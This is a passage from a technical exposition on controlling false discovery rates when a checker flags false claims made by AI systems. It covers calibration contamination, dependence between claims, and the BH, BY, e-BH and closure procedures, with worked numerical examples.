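Calibration claims must also go through the same filters as new ones. In the two-stage citation checker, the language model judged only the references that a rule-based program couldn't settle, so its calibration set should contain only genuine references that the program couldn't settle. These are probably harder than average. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a conformal p-value calculated this way is valid for the selected cases, provided the selection rule treats calibration and new cases alike.

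### Wrong labels in the calibration set

People who assemble a calibration set of true claims sometimes include a false one by mistake. The checker usually rates such claims as suspicious, which raises the p-values of the claims being tested. This makes true claims less likely to be wrongly flagged, but it also makes false ones harder to catch.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) prove this in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* and measure the effect on six image datasets, where the task was to detect images from a different source. The table shows their averages for a target false positive rate of 1%.

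| Foreign images in the calibration set | False positive rate, set left as it was | False positive rate, most suspicious items deleted | False positive rate, Label-Trim | Detections with a perfectly clean set, relative to the set left as it was | Detections with Label-Trim, relative to the set left as it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.17 times | 1.17 times |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 1.55 times | 1.52 times |
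| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 1.96 times | 1.79 times |

Contamination is much more damaging when BH sets the cutoff. Suppose the mislabelled claims get the same scores as other false claims, and let c be their share of the calibration set. At a cutoff that catches a share d of false claims, the mislabelled ones alone raise the p-value to at least cd. In the example batch, the false claims caught at that cutoff allow a p-value of at most 0.10 × 0.02 × d, or 0.002d. So if more than 0.2% of the calibration claims are false, BH will typically flag nothing, however good the checker is. At 0.1%, it would catch about 26 false claims instead of 40. A deployer therefore can't calibrate on a random sample of its system's unverified output, since 2% of that would be false.

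If mislabelled false claims instead look less suspicious than true ones, the p-values will be too small. But Bashari and colleagues prove a bound which implies that this can raise the false positive rate only slightly. With 5% contamination, a rate of 1% could rise to at most about 1.05%.

Leaving difficult true claims out of the calibration set does far more harm. A deployer who deletes the most suspicious calibration claims, assuming they are mislabelled, will also delete some true claims that merely look suspicious. In the image experiments, such deletions raised the false positive rate to as much as 3.6%, against a target of 1%. In the example batch, deleting the most suspicious 1% of a clean calibration set would leave about 98 live true claims more suspicious than any remaining calibration claim. They would all get the smallest possible p-value, and about half of BH's flags would be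 wrong. Dropping claims the deployer couldn't confirm, and keeping only those that were easy to verify, has the same effect but is harder to notice.

Bashari and colleagues propose Label-Trim, which has people check the most suspicious calibration items and removes only those that turn out to be false. With 50 checks, it recovered most of the lost detections and kept the false positive rate at or below 1%. Checking a random sample of 50 items instead, and calibrating on that sample alone, detected nothing because the smallest possible p-value was about 0.02.

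Their guarantee covers the false positive rate at a fixed cutoff, and it holds only if the number of checks is at most the cutoff times n + 1, where n is the number of calibration claims. With 10,000 calibration claims and BH's cutoff of 0.00045, the limit is four checks. In their experiments, the method still worked beyond this limit, but they didn't test it with BH.

### When the checker changes after calibration

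If the checker changes and the deployer keeps the old calibration scores, the deployer is comparing scores from two different checkers. A stricter version makes the p-values too small, which increases false accusations, and a more lenient one makes them too large, which lets more false claims through. The checker can change without any action by the deployer, as it did when the false positive rate of Claude Opus 4.7 doubled between May and September 2026. A database outage can have the same effect.

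The deployer should therefore store the calibration claims as well as their scores, and run them through the checker again with each batch, using the same prompt, tools and settings. This takes computing time but no new human work, since the claims are still true. Mixing them with the live claims also exposes both to the same outages.

Calibration claims can become unrepresentative even if they are rerun, because a newer model may have seen them during its training. They then look less suspicious than equally true claims that are new to the model, and the p-values of the new claims are again too small. The deployer therefore has to keep adding recently verified claims and retiring old ones.

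## Does the guarantee survive when claims depend on one another?

The proof for BH assumed that each true claim's p-value is independent of all the others, which is rarely true of an AI system's claims. One response may contain twenty claims drawn from a single document, and if the checker can't find that document, all twenty look suspicious. A model that has learned something false repeats it in many answers. The same checker also checks the whole batch, so a gap in its knowledge, such as papers published after its training data ends, affects many true claims at once.

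Dependence is a different problem from invalid p-values. Validity concerns one claim at a time, so the p-values of several true claims can each be valid and still tend to be small together. Suppose a checker rates references to recent papers as more suspicious. If recent papers are as common in the calibration set as in live use, the p-values are valid, but those of the recent references in a single response will tend to be small together. If the calibration set contains no recent papers, the p-values of genuine recent references are too small, and no correction for dependence can fix that. In the earlier example of three similar models, where the deployer wrongly assumed independent errors, even the strict correction described below could have accepted every unanimous flag, including up to 285 false accusations.

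Dependence within the calibration set alone can make p-values invalid. Suppose 1,000 calibration claims come from only ten responses, and the 100 claims in each response all get the same score. A true claim from an eleventh response has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring worse than all of them, which would give it a p-value of 1/1,001. A p-value that small should occur at most 0.1% of the time, but here it occurs about 9% of the time. Taking one calibration claim from each of 1,000 responses is much safer.

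### Positive dependence

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that BH keeps its guarantee under a form of positive dependence called positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS), where the subset is the true claims.

The definition relies on increasing sets. A collection of possible p-value lists is increasing if, whenever a list belongs to it, raising any of the p-values in that list gives another list that belongs to it. The lists for which BH flags at most 20 claims are an example, since raising p-values can only reduce the number of flags. The p-values of a batch are PRDS if, for every true claim i and every increasing set A,

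P(the batch's p-values are in A | pᵢ ≤ x) never falls as x rises

In words, the less suspicious a true claim looks, the more likely the rest of the batch is to look unsuspicious too. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) uses this version. The original condition has pᵢ = x instead of pᵢ ≤ x and is slightly stricter. Independent p-values satisfy both.

Under PRDS, the FDR of BH is at most αm₀/m, where m₀ is the number of true claims. That is the same bound as under independence. Fithian and Lei explain why positive dependence tends to help. If a true claim gets a small p-value mostly when BH is flagging many other claims as well, the false accusation makes up a smaller share of the list. (False accusations do tend to arrive together, so single batches vary more.)

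The independence proof set a true claim's p-value p to 0, counted the resulting flags r, and used the fact that r reveals nothing about p. Under dependence it may reveal a lot, so this step has to go. Let R be the actual number of flags and tᵣ = αr/m the BH line at rank r. The claim's contribution to the FDR is the sum, over r from 1 to m, of

(1/r) × P(p ≤ tᵣ and R = r)

Since the claim is true, P(p ≤ tᵣ) is at most αr/m, so each term is at most α/m times P(R = r | p ≤ tᵣ). That probability is a difference:

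P(R ≤ r | p ≤ tᵣ) − P(R ≤ r − 1 | p ≤ tᵣ)

"At most r − 1 flags" describes an increasing set, so by PRDS the second probability cannot increase when we tighten the condition p ≤ tᵣ to p ≤ tᵣ₋₁. This replacement therefore gives an upper bound on the difference. The second probability now equals the first probability in the term for r − 1, so the terms cancel in a chain when we sum over r, leaving at most 1. Each true claim therefore contributes at most α/m, as before.

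PRDS is quite restrictive. Fithian and Lei note that for one-sided tests on jointly normal scores, it holds if and only if no two scores are negatively correlated. For two-sided tests, it fails if there is any correlation. This happens, for example, when a checker flags reported temperatures that are too high or too low and its sensors share an error.

### Claims that share a calibration set

Sharing a calibration set makes the conformal p-values in a batch dependent, but only weakly. Bates and colleagues show that, when scores have no ties, the p-values of any two true claims have a correlation of exactly 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration claims. With 4,998 calibration claims, the correlation is 0.0002.

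They also prove that these p-values are PRDS, which is why BH controls the FDR with them. In *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, Araz and Spannowsky (2026) illustrate this with simulated data. They tested 200 regions, ten of which contained a real signal, against one calibration set. They repeated the simulation 2,000 times at each target level, and the average share of false discoveries stayed at or below the target.

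Even such a small correlation can make other methods unreliable. Fisher's combination test merges all the p-values in a batch to test whether every claim in it is true. Bates and colleagues calculate that with large samples, and three times as many new claims as calibration claims, a Fisher test set to a 5% error rate raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time. However, they prove that BH with Storey's adjustment, which estimates how many claims are true, still controls the FDR under this dependence, provided that the cutoff λ is a multiple of 1/(n + 1).

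All of these positive results require the true claims in the batch to be independent of one another and of the calibration data, so their p-values may be linked only through the shared calibration set. Two true claims from one response about an obscure subject will often break this condition, because they rest on the same source and the checker has information from it for both claims or for neither. Each p-value can still be valid, but the results no longer cover the batch. PRDS may well hold anyway, since missing information pushes both scores in the same direction, but the deployer would be relying on a plausible assumption that hasn't been proved.

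Araz and Spannowsky also note that PRDS is not established for two variants of the method, weighted conformal p-values and calibration within groups, so they use a stricter correction for both. For groups, the stricter correction seems unnecessary if each kind of claim has its own calibration set and the true claims are independent. The p-values of different groups are then independent, so PRDS within each group implies PRDS for the whole batch.

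### When one claim's bad score improves another's

Suppose a model gives two dates for the same meeting, and the first is right. A checker that compares the dates will sometimes be misled, and whatever makes the right date seem less likely will then make the wrong one seem more likely, which is the opposite of the positive dependence that PRDS requires.

For a batch of just these two claims and α = 10%, BH flags both if both p-values are at most 0.10, and otherwise flags one if its p-value is at most 0.05. Suppose the right date's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. When it is at most 0.05, the wrong date's p-value is 1; otherwise, the wrong date's p-value is 0.001. So 5% of the time, BH flags only the right date, and its one flag is wrong. Another 5% of the time, when the right date's p-value is between 0.05 and 0.10, BH flags both dates, and half the flags are wrong.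 The FDR is therefore 5% + 2.5% = 7.5%, compared with 5% if the p-values were independent.

A judge that ranks claims against each other makes their ranks negatively correlated, because only one claim can be ranked the most suspicious. If ten true claims get the ranks 1 to 10 at random, the ranks of any two claims have a correlation of −1/9. The deployer can avoid this by having the judge score each claim separately.

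In a large batch, contradictory pairs hardly change the FDR. Suppose each of the 200 false claims in the example batch contradicts one true claim. BH's typical cutoff there is 0.00045, so those 200 true claims produce about 0.09 false accusations on average, out of roughly four in total. Even when one of them is flagged and its false partner isn't, the list has 44 claims instead of 45.

Theory on negative dependence is recent. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) describes its results on BH as the first of their kind. *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (2024) cites Chi and colleagues' finding that the FDR of BH is only slightly above its usual level when the p-values are weakly negatively dependent on those of the true claims.

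### How bad can it get?

If every claim in a batch is true, the FDR is the chance that BH flags at least one claim. For 10,000 true claims and α = 10%, that chance varies with how the p-values depend on one another.

| Relation between the p-values | FDR of BH at 10% |
|---|---|
| All independent | 10% |
| All identical | 10% |
| Half equal to u, the other half to 1 − u | 10% |
| Worst possible | 98% |

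The third row thoroughly violates PRDS, yet BH still meets its target. Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, stresses that PRDS is sufficient for BH but not necessary. BH requires only one inequality. Suppose each true claim scores 1/c if its p-value is at or below c, BH's cutoff in the batch, and 0 otherwise. The expected average of these scores must be at most 1.

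The worst case is contrived. With probability 10%, exactly one claim gets a p-value of 0.00001 or less. With probability 5%, exactly two claims get p-values between 0.00001 and 0.00002. In general, with probability 10%/k, exactly k claims get p-values in the k-th interval of width 0.00001. These claims are picked at random, and all the others get p-values above 0.10. Any given claim lands in the k-th interval with probability 10%/k × k/10,000, or 0.001%, which is the width of the interval, so every p-value is valid. But the small p-values always come in exactly the number required for BH to flag them, so the chance of a flag is 10% × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000), or 98%.

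A real checker probably wouldn't make errors in such exact numbers. Fithian and Lei say it is widely believed that BH is more often too strict than too lenient under the dependence that arises in practice, and that many people use it where PRDS doesn't hold. Jin and Candès's experiments with weighted conformal p-values, mentioned earlier, are consistent with that belief, but they didn't test twenty claims from one response.

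Wang and Ramdas cite an intermediate result, a theorem by Su. Under a condition slightly weaker than PRDS, it limits the FDR to α(1 + log(1/α)), regardless of batch size. At α = 10%, the limit is 33%. Running BH at about 2% would lower the limit to 10%.

### The correction for any dependence

Benjamini and Yekutieli also proved that the FDR of BH can never exceed α × (m₀/m) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m), however the p-values depend on one another. The bound follows from dividing the range from 0 to α into m intervals of width α/m. If a true claim's p-value is in the j-th interval, BH can flag that claim only by flagging at least j claims, so it adds at most 1/j to the fraction of flagged claims that are true. An evenly spread p-value lands in each interval with probability α/m, so each true claim adds at most α/m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) to the FDR. Multiplying by the number of true claims, m₀, gives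 the bound.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure (BY) therefore divides α by that sum and runs BH at the result. For 10,000 claims, the sum is about 9.79, so a deployer that wants an FDR of 10% runs BH at about 1.02%. Wang and Ramdas note that no smaller divisor works in general, which agrees with the 98% in the table.

With the same bell-curve checker as before and a target of 10%, the cost looks like this.

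| False claims among 10,000 | Caught by BH | Caught by BY | Caught by Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 6 or 7 | 7 or 8 |
| 1,000 | 469 | 118 | 38 |
| 3,000 | 2,044 | 741 | 113 |

In the example batch, BY does no better than the Bonferroni correction, which also works under any dependence. When BY flags k claims, its cutoff is αk/(9.79m), which is above Bonferroni's α/m only if k is at least 10. A deployer that expects only a few flags has no reason to use BY.

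BY is weak partly because it spreads its allowance for error over every possible list length from 1 to 10,000. Fithian and Lei describe a generalisation by Blanchard and Roquain that lets the user choose how to spread it. At one extreme, the deployer can put the whole allowance on a single length. Suppose it expects at least 20 flags. Before seeing the batch, it decides to flag every claim with a p-value up to 20 × 0.10/10,000 = 0.0002 if there are at least 20 such claims, and to flag nothing otherwise. However the claims depend on one another, at most 9,800 × 0.0002 = 1.96 true claims meet the cutoff on average. Any list contains at least 20 flags, so the FDR is at most 1.96/20, or 9.8%.

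In the bell-curve example, this rule catches about 29 false claims, four times as many as BY. But it flags nothing if fewer than 20 claims pass. That would happen in about one batch in a hundred if scores were independent, and more often if they were clustered or if the AI system had improved since the deployer chose the number.

### Conditional calibration

BY is designed for the worst possible dependence. A deployer that knows how the scores depend on one another can instead use Fithian and Lei's conditional calibration, which gives each claim its own cutoff, chosen to limit that claim's contribution to the FDR to α/m.

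1. For each claim, remove from all the other scores the part that this claim's score predicts. Suppose two normal scores, each with a standard deviation of 1, have a correlation of 0.6, and the claim scores 1.5 while its neighbour scores 2.0. What remains of the neighbour's score is 2.0 − 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.1, and this remainder is independent of the claim's own score.
2. Hold the remainders fixed and vary the claim's score over everything it could have been if the claim were true. At a score of 3.0, for example, the neighbour's score would have been 1.1 + 0.6 × 3.0 = 2.9. Rerun BH for each possible score and calculate the claim's average contribution to the FDR.
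3. Find the highest BH level at which that average is at most α/m. Flag the claim if its BH-adjusted p-value is at or below this level.
4. The calculation in the second step uses an estimate of how many claims will end up flagged. If the final list is shorter than the estimate for any flagged claim, drop some flags at random by a fixed rule.

The resulting procedure, dBH, controls the FDR without assuming PRDS. Under positive dependence it flags at least as many claims as BH, and some versions flag at least as many as BY under any dependence, and usually far more. Fithian and Lei report that dBH performed much like BH in their experiments.

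But it needs the joint distribution of the scores, or at least much of it, and their paper concentrates on normal scores and linear regression. That might suit sensors with known noise. For a language model judging citations, the deployer would have to estimate the correlations from many past responses with verified claims, and the guarantee would depend on how accurate those estimates were.

### Flagging with e-values

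An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against a claim whose expected value is at most 1 if the claim is true. It is like the money someone has after starting with $1 and betting against the claim at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. Ending up with $50 is strong evidence that the claim is false. If E is an e-value, 1/E is a valid p-value, because a non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 can reach 50 at most one time in 50.

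Wang and Ramdas's e-BH procedure sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(kα). It flags the k claims with the largest e-values. For ten claims and α = 10%, the k-th e-value must be at least 100/k.

| Rank k | e-value | Required: 100/k | Large enough? | Does e-BH flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | Yes | Yes |
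| 3 | 36 | 33.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 24 | 25 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 21 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 9 | 16.7 | No | No |
| 7 | 2 | 14.3 | No | No |
| 8–10 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 12.5, 11.1, 10 | No | No |

e-BH is BH applied to the values 1/E, but unlike BH with ordinary p-values, it controls the FDR under any dependence with no correction. If e-BH makes R flags, each flagged claim has an e-value of at least m/(αR), so 1/R is at most αE/m. A true claim therefore contributes at most αE/m to the false discovery proportion, which averages at most α/m because E averages at most 1. Summing over the true claims, of which there are at most m, bounds the FDR by α without any assumption about how the claims depend on one another.

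Small errors in the e-values also weaken the guarantee only slightly. If the e-values of true claims average up to 1.2 instead of 1, the limit on the FDR rises from 10% to 12%. Wang and Ramdas know of no comparably simple result for BH.

The drawback of e-BH is its low power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* observes that the actual FDR of e-BH is often far below the target, and uses what is known about the e-values' dependence to raise them. The loss of power is especially large when the e-values are converted from p-values. One valid conversion, 0.5/√p, turns 0.001, the smallest of the ten p-values in the earlier BH example, into 15.8. e-BH needs 100 to flag a single claim, and the other converted values also fall short, so it flags nothing where BH flagged six claims.

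Even well-built e-values can do badly when false claims are rare. A natural choice is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a score is among false claims than among true ones. In the bell-curve example batch, e-BH with likelihood ratios would flag anything in fewer than one batch in ten. The rule with at least 20 planned flags is also a case of e-BH, but it catches about 29 false claims. It gives an e-value of 1/0.0002 = 5,000 to each claim that passes the cutoff and 0 to the rest. The form of the e-value therefore matters a lot, and the deployer has to choose it in advance. Wang and Ramdas also allow the user to multiply the e-values by a "boosting" factor if the distribution of the e-values for true claims is known. They say factors between 1.3 and 10 are common in stylised settings.

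So e-values are most useful when the evidence is produced as e-values from the start. The average of several e-values is always an e-value, so a deployer can average the evidence from three checkers without knowing how correlated their errors are. The deployer can also multiply e-values from successive checks, as long as each one's expected value for a true claim, given the earlier results, is at most 1.

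Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose e-BH for this kind of reason in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*. They had language models propose patterns in another model's behaviour, such as a tendency to write summaries over a certain length, and the proposed patterns could be correlated in any way. Without e-BH, existing methods had FDRs of roughly 40% to 95%. With e-BH and fresh test data, the FDR fell to around the 10% target, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average for the same number of queries. Part of that loss comes from setting aside half the queries for testing. Their own method, DISCO, recovers some of the lost power because users don't have to fix the number of hypotheses beforehand.

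### Recent improvements

*Bringing closure to FDR control* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2025) found that e-BH can be stricter than it needs to be. Its procedure, closed e-BH, considers every possible set of true claims. For each set, it calculates what share of a proposed list would be false accusations if exactly those claims were true, and requires the set's average e-value to be at least that share divided by α. One of these sets is the real one, so the real share of false accusations is at most α times that set's average e-value. This average is itself an e-value, so its expected value is at most 1, and the expected share of false accusations is at most α.

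Xu and colleagues give an example of three claims with e-values of 60, 39 and 11, and α = 5%. Plain e-BH sets thresholds of 60, 30 and 20 for the largest, second-largest and smallest e-values, so it flags the first two claims. (Xu and colleagues count only one flag, but 39 is above 30.) To flag all three, closed e-BH requires each e-value to be at least 6.7, the average of every pair to be at least 13.3, and the average of all three to be at least 20. All of these conditions hold, so it flags the third claim as well. In the ten-claim table above, closed e-BH would add the sixth claim, whose e-value is 9.

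The same idea gives a closed version of BY that never flags fewer claims than the original. Closed e-BH also lets the deployer choose α after seeing the evidence, which BH doesn't allow. The guarantee then changes slightly, so that the false discovery proportion divided by the chosen α averages at most 1. But the published algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of claims, so a batch of 10,000 could need about a trillion steps.

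Sun and Wang (2026), in *Admissibility and Complete Classes for False Discovery Rate Control with E-values*, show that for any procedure that controls the FDR with arbitrary e-values, some version of closed e-BH with weighted averages flags at least as much. At FDR levels below 50%, if a version gives every e-value a positive weight and adds no constant to the average, no other procedure with the same guarantee always flags at least as much and sometimes flags more. Any further gain has to come from extra information, such as prior data for setting the weights or knowledge of the dependence.

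Goeman applied the closure idea to BH. The resulting procedure, closed BH, is valid under PRDS and never flags fewer claims than BH. On a standard dataset of 4,919 hypotheses with a target of 10%, it makes 1,856 discoveries, compared with 1,728 for BH. On another dataset with 15 hypotheses, both make the same nine discoveries. The gains come mainly when many of the claims are false, so a deployer whose system is mostly right can expect little improvement.

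### Choosing a procedure

Plain BH is the right choice for claims from separate responses that share only a calibration set, and the proof covers this case. If the batch has many false claims, closed BH may flag some additional claims under the same conditions.

When each response contributes several claims, BH is still a reasonable default for flags that go to human reviewers, because the errors mostly push the scores in the same direction and a false discovery rate slightly above 10% would waste little of the reviewers' time. A deployer that wants a proven guarantee can check one random claim per response, as long as different responses don't rely on the same source or belief. It can also test each response as a whole, and calibrate on responses in which every claim is known to be true.

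A few contradictory claims in a large batch don't justify abandoning BH. They matter more in a small batch, where the Bonferroni correction loses little power.

If flags lead to automatic penalties and the dependence is unknown, the deployer needs a method that works under any dependence. Bonferroni is best when the deployer expects only a handful of flags. If past batches reliably produced dozens, the rule with a planned minimum number of flags catches far more. BY is the fallback when the number of flags is likely to be large but hard to predict. Closed e-BH suits evidence that arrives as e-values, particularly from several correlated checkers, and conditional calibration suits the rare checker whose joint error distribution is known.

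## What does the guarantee say about one particular batch, and how can it be checked?

BH and its relatives limit the average FDP over many batches, but a deployer deletes claims or accuses people based on a single batch. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 true claims that all rest on the same source, so the checker gives them all the same p-value, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If that p-value is above 0.10, BH at 10% flags nothing. If it is 0.10 or lower, the last rank qualifies and BH flags all 1,000 claims. On average, this happens in one batch out of ten, so the FDR is exactly 10%, but the FDP in any one batch is either 0 or 100%.

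### Batches with no false claims

When a batch contains no false claims, the FDR is the same as the family-wise error rate. A 10% target then means that one batch in ten contains flags, all of them wrong.

The FDR doesn't measure how many people are accused. If the 1,000 p-values were independent, BH would still flag something in 10% of batches, but about four-fifths of those batches would have only one flag. The average across all batches would be 0.12 false accusations per batch, compared with 100 when all the claims share a source.

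No procedure can guarantee a limit on the share of wrong flags among only the batches with at least one flag, as Efron (2010) explains in *False Discovery Rate Control*. When there are no false claims, every flag is wrong, so that share is 100% for any rule that ever flags anything. So if an AI system is accurate enough to produce many batches without a false claim, an FDR target of 10% doesn't make a flag 90% likely to be right.

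### How far a batch can stray from the average

A less extreme example has 100 responses with ten claims each. In 20 of the responses, every claim is so obviously false that its p-value is practically zero. Every claim in the other 80 is true. BH at 10% always flags all 200 false claims, and its FDR is 8% in each row below.

| How the 800 true claims are linked | Standard deviation of the FDP | Chance that the FDP exceeds 10% | Chance that it exceeds 15% |
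|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 2 points | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| The ten claims in a response share one p-value | 6 points | 28% | 13% |
| All 800 share one p-value | 24 points | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, false accusations come in groups of ten. About 18% of batches have none, and 13% have 40 or more. In the last row, one batch in ten has 800 false accusations. Claims in real responses are usually less tightly linked than in the middle row, so the spread of false accusations would probably be between those in the first two rows.

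The FDP also varies a lot when there are few flags, even if all errors are independent. In the example batch of 10,000 claims, BH at 10% typically makes about 45 flags. An average of four are wrong, but the number could easily be two or seven, so the FDP has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. With the fixed 5% cutoff, the standard deviation was only one point because there were 650 flags.

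Efron measured the effect of correlation in a simulation with 3,000 tests, 150 of them with a real effect. He ran BH at 10% on 1,000 simulated batches with independent scores and 1,000 with correlated ones, where the typical correlation between two scores was 0.1. The average FDP was 9.5% with independent scores and 7.5% with correlated ones, so BH met its target both times. But correlation raised the standard deviation of the FDP from 3.8 to 6.4 percentage points, with more batches at both very low and very high FDPs. The average number of flags was 65 in one case and 63 in the other, so it was little help in detecting the wider spread.

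If the cutoff is fixed, correlation affects the variance of the number of false accusations but not the average. Owen (2005), in *Variance of the number of false discoveries*, shows that the variance formula for independent tests is inadequate when tests are correlated. In the example batch, the 5% cutoff wrongly flags 490 true claims on average, with a standard deviation of 22 if errors are independent. If the true claims came in groups of ten that were always flagged or cleared together, the average would still be 490, but the standard deviation would be 68.

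Mei, Yu and Jiang (2022), in *Asymptotic Uncertainty of False Discovery Proportion*, worked out what this does to the FDP. For a large batch, a fixed cutoff and weak dependence, their result amounts to

variance of the FDP ≈ [S² × Var(V) + V² × Var(S) − 2VS × Cov(V, S)] / R⁴

where V, S and R are the average numbers of false accusations, correct flags and all flags. Weak dependence leaves the average FDP almost unchanged, but it usually makes Var(V) larger. They also prove that in two-sided tests, any correlation between two true claims' scores makes wrong flags on them tend to coincide, even if the correlation is negative. In simulations with 2,000 tests, 50 real effects and a cutoff of 0.02, the standard deviation was 3.9 points for independent tests and between 5 and 7 points for six kinds of dependence.

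The difference was larger in real data. Mei and colleagues looked for genetic variants associated with the activity of one gene, and estimated that the standard deviation of the FDP was four to seven times what it would be under independence. For one list of 73 variants, the estimated FDP was 31.5%. Adding two standard deviations gives 62%, or 38% if the standard deviation is calculated assuming independence.

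A larger batch doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bickel (2004), in *On "Strong control, conservative point estimation and simultaneous conservative consistency of false discovery rates"*, points out that an FDR estimate guaranteed to converge eventually can still be very imprecise after several thousand tests. He found unacceptably wide confidence intervals in genetic data with long-range correlations. An AI checker could face a similar problem if a belief affects claims throughout the batch.

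Bad luck can also persist across batches, because a deployer normally reuses one calibration set, and an unlucky set makes the p-values too small in every batch. Bates and colleagues propose larger p-values to address this problem. If the claims are independent, these p-values are also independent once the calibration set is fixed, so they can be used in any procedure that requires independence.

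### Limiting the chance of a bad batch

A deployer that cares about each batch can limit the false discovery exceedance, which is the probability that the FDP exceeds a chosen value. For example, it might require that the FDP exceed 10% in at most 5% of batches.

An FDR target implies only a weak limit of this kind. If the FDP were at least x in more than FDR/x of batches, those batches alone would push the average FDP above the FDR. So with an FDR of 10%, half or more of the flags can be wrong in at most 20% of batches. To get the 5% limit above this way, the deployer would have to run BH at 0.5%. In the example batch, with the same bell-curve checker, that would catch two or three false claims, while the Bonferroni correction at 5% catches about five and gives a stronger guarantee.

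Lehmann and Romano (2005), in *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, gave a rule that aims at the exceedance directly. To keep the probability of an FDP above γ to at most δ, it compares the k-th smallest p-value with

(⌊γk⌋ + 1) × δ / (m + ⌊γk⌋ + 1 − k)

where ⌊γk⌋ is γk rounded down. It starts at the smallest p-value and stops at the first one that is too large. The true claims may depend on one another in any way, provided their p-values are independent of those of the false claims. With γ at 10% and δ at 5%, the first nine thresholds are almost the same as Bonferroni's, because one wrong flag among nine already exceeds 10%. The rule therefore gains nothing in the example batch. With 3,000 false claims, it would catch about 490, compared with 2,044 for BH at 10% and about 80 for Bonferroni at 5%.

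### Bounds that allow the user to choose

Even an exceedance guarantee covers only the full list that the procedure produces. If reviewers drop some flags, or publish only those that concern one author, it doesn't cover the smaller list. The method in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (Goeman and Solari, 2011) lets the user look at the data, pick any list and get an upper bound on the number of true claims in it. The bounds for all possible lists hold at once with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

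The method uses the closure idea that later led to closed BH. For every set of claims, it tests the hypothesis that they are all true, with a 10% error rate per test. It counts a collection of claims as possibly all true if at least one set containing that collection passes its test. The bound for a list is the size of the largest such collection within it.

One of the sets contains exactly the true claims, and its test wrongly rejects it at most 10% of the time. Whenever that set passes, the bound for any list is at least the number of true claims in the list, because those claims all belong to a set that passed. All the bounds therefore hold whenever this one test is right, so the user can choose any list.

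Simes's test is a common choice for testing each set. It rejects the set if running BH on that set alone would flag something. Applied to the earlier ten p-values (0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.041, 0.045, 0.052, 0.30, 0.45, 0.62 and 0.88), it gives these bounds.

| Flags the user keeps | Maximum number of true claims among them, with 90% confidence |
|---|---|
| The 3 with the smallest p-values | 0 |
| The smallest 4 | 1 |
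| The smallest 5 | 2 |
| The smallest 6 | 3 |

The claims with p-values of 0.041, 0.045 and 0.052 could all be true because the set of seven they form with the four unflagged claims passes. Their p-values are above the first three lines for that set, which are 0.014, 0.029 and 0.043. These are three of the six claims that BH flagged at 10%, so a list with an FDR of 10% can still have a bound of 50% on its FDP.

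Simes's test is valid for independent p-values and under PRDS. For the 1,000 claims with a shared source, the bounds fail in one batch out of ten, the same batches in which BH flags every claim as false. The method makes that risk explicit but can't remove it. If the dependence is unknown, *Lower bounds for the number of false null hypotheses for multiple testing* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2005) provides a more limited result, a lower bound on the number of false claims in the whole batch.

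Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing*, instead suppose that the deployer knows the scores of all the true claims in this batch, but not which score belongs to which claim. The deployer could then count the true claims beyond any cutoff, calculate the FDP exactly and choose the loosest cutoff with an FDP of at most 10%. That would limit the FDP in the batch itself, however the claims depended on one another.

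In practice, the deployer has to estimate the distribution of those scores. Zheng and colleagues do so from at least three scores per claim, and prove that the FDP stays within its limit as the batch becomes very large. In their simulations, the method remained reliable under strong dependence, where some methods designed to model that dependence failed. But the estimation assumes that a claim's scores are independent given whether the claim is true, which may not hold if the scores come from three language models that make the same mistakes.

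### Reviewing a sample of the flags

All these limits depend on assumptions about the p-values, so the deployer should also check some flags by hand. If BH flags only 45 claims, reviewers can check them all. For a longer list, they can check a random sample and calculate an upper bound on the share of flags in the full list that are wrong.

Suppose they draw 100 flags at random and find 5 false accusations. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the share p at which a sample with 5 or fewer would have only a 5% chance:

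Σ (from i = 0 to 5) C(100, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(100, i) is the number of ways to choose i flags out of 100. The solution is 10.2%, so the deployer can be 95% confident that no more than 10.2% of the list is wrong. The sample narrowly fails to confirm a limit of 10%, even though only 5% of it was wrong. With 4 false accusations the bound would be 8.9%, and with none it would be 3.0%. Doubling the sample and finding 10 in 200 would give 8.3%. (The same kind of bound can also be used to set a checker's threshold in the first place.)

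The sample has to be random. If reviewers start with the most suspicious flags, they will find too few mistakes, because flags near the cutoff are wrong more often.

Clustering doesn't affect the bound for this batch if reviewers draw flags individually from the whole list, because the list is already fixed and the only randomness is in which flags they draw. But reviewers might find it quicker to pick 20 responses and check all five flags in each. If the flags in a response are always all right or all wrong, 5 wrong flags out of 100 amount to one wrong response out of 20, and the upper bound rises to 21.6%. If the correlation within a response is 0.5, the 100 flags are worth about 33 independent ones by the formula for the effective number of judges, and the bound is roughly 16%.

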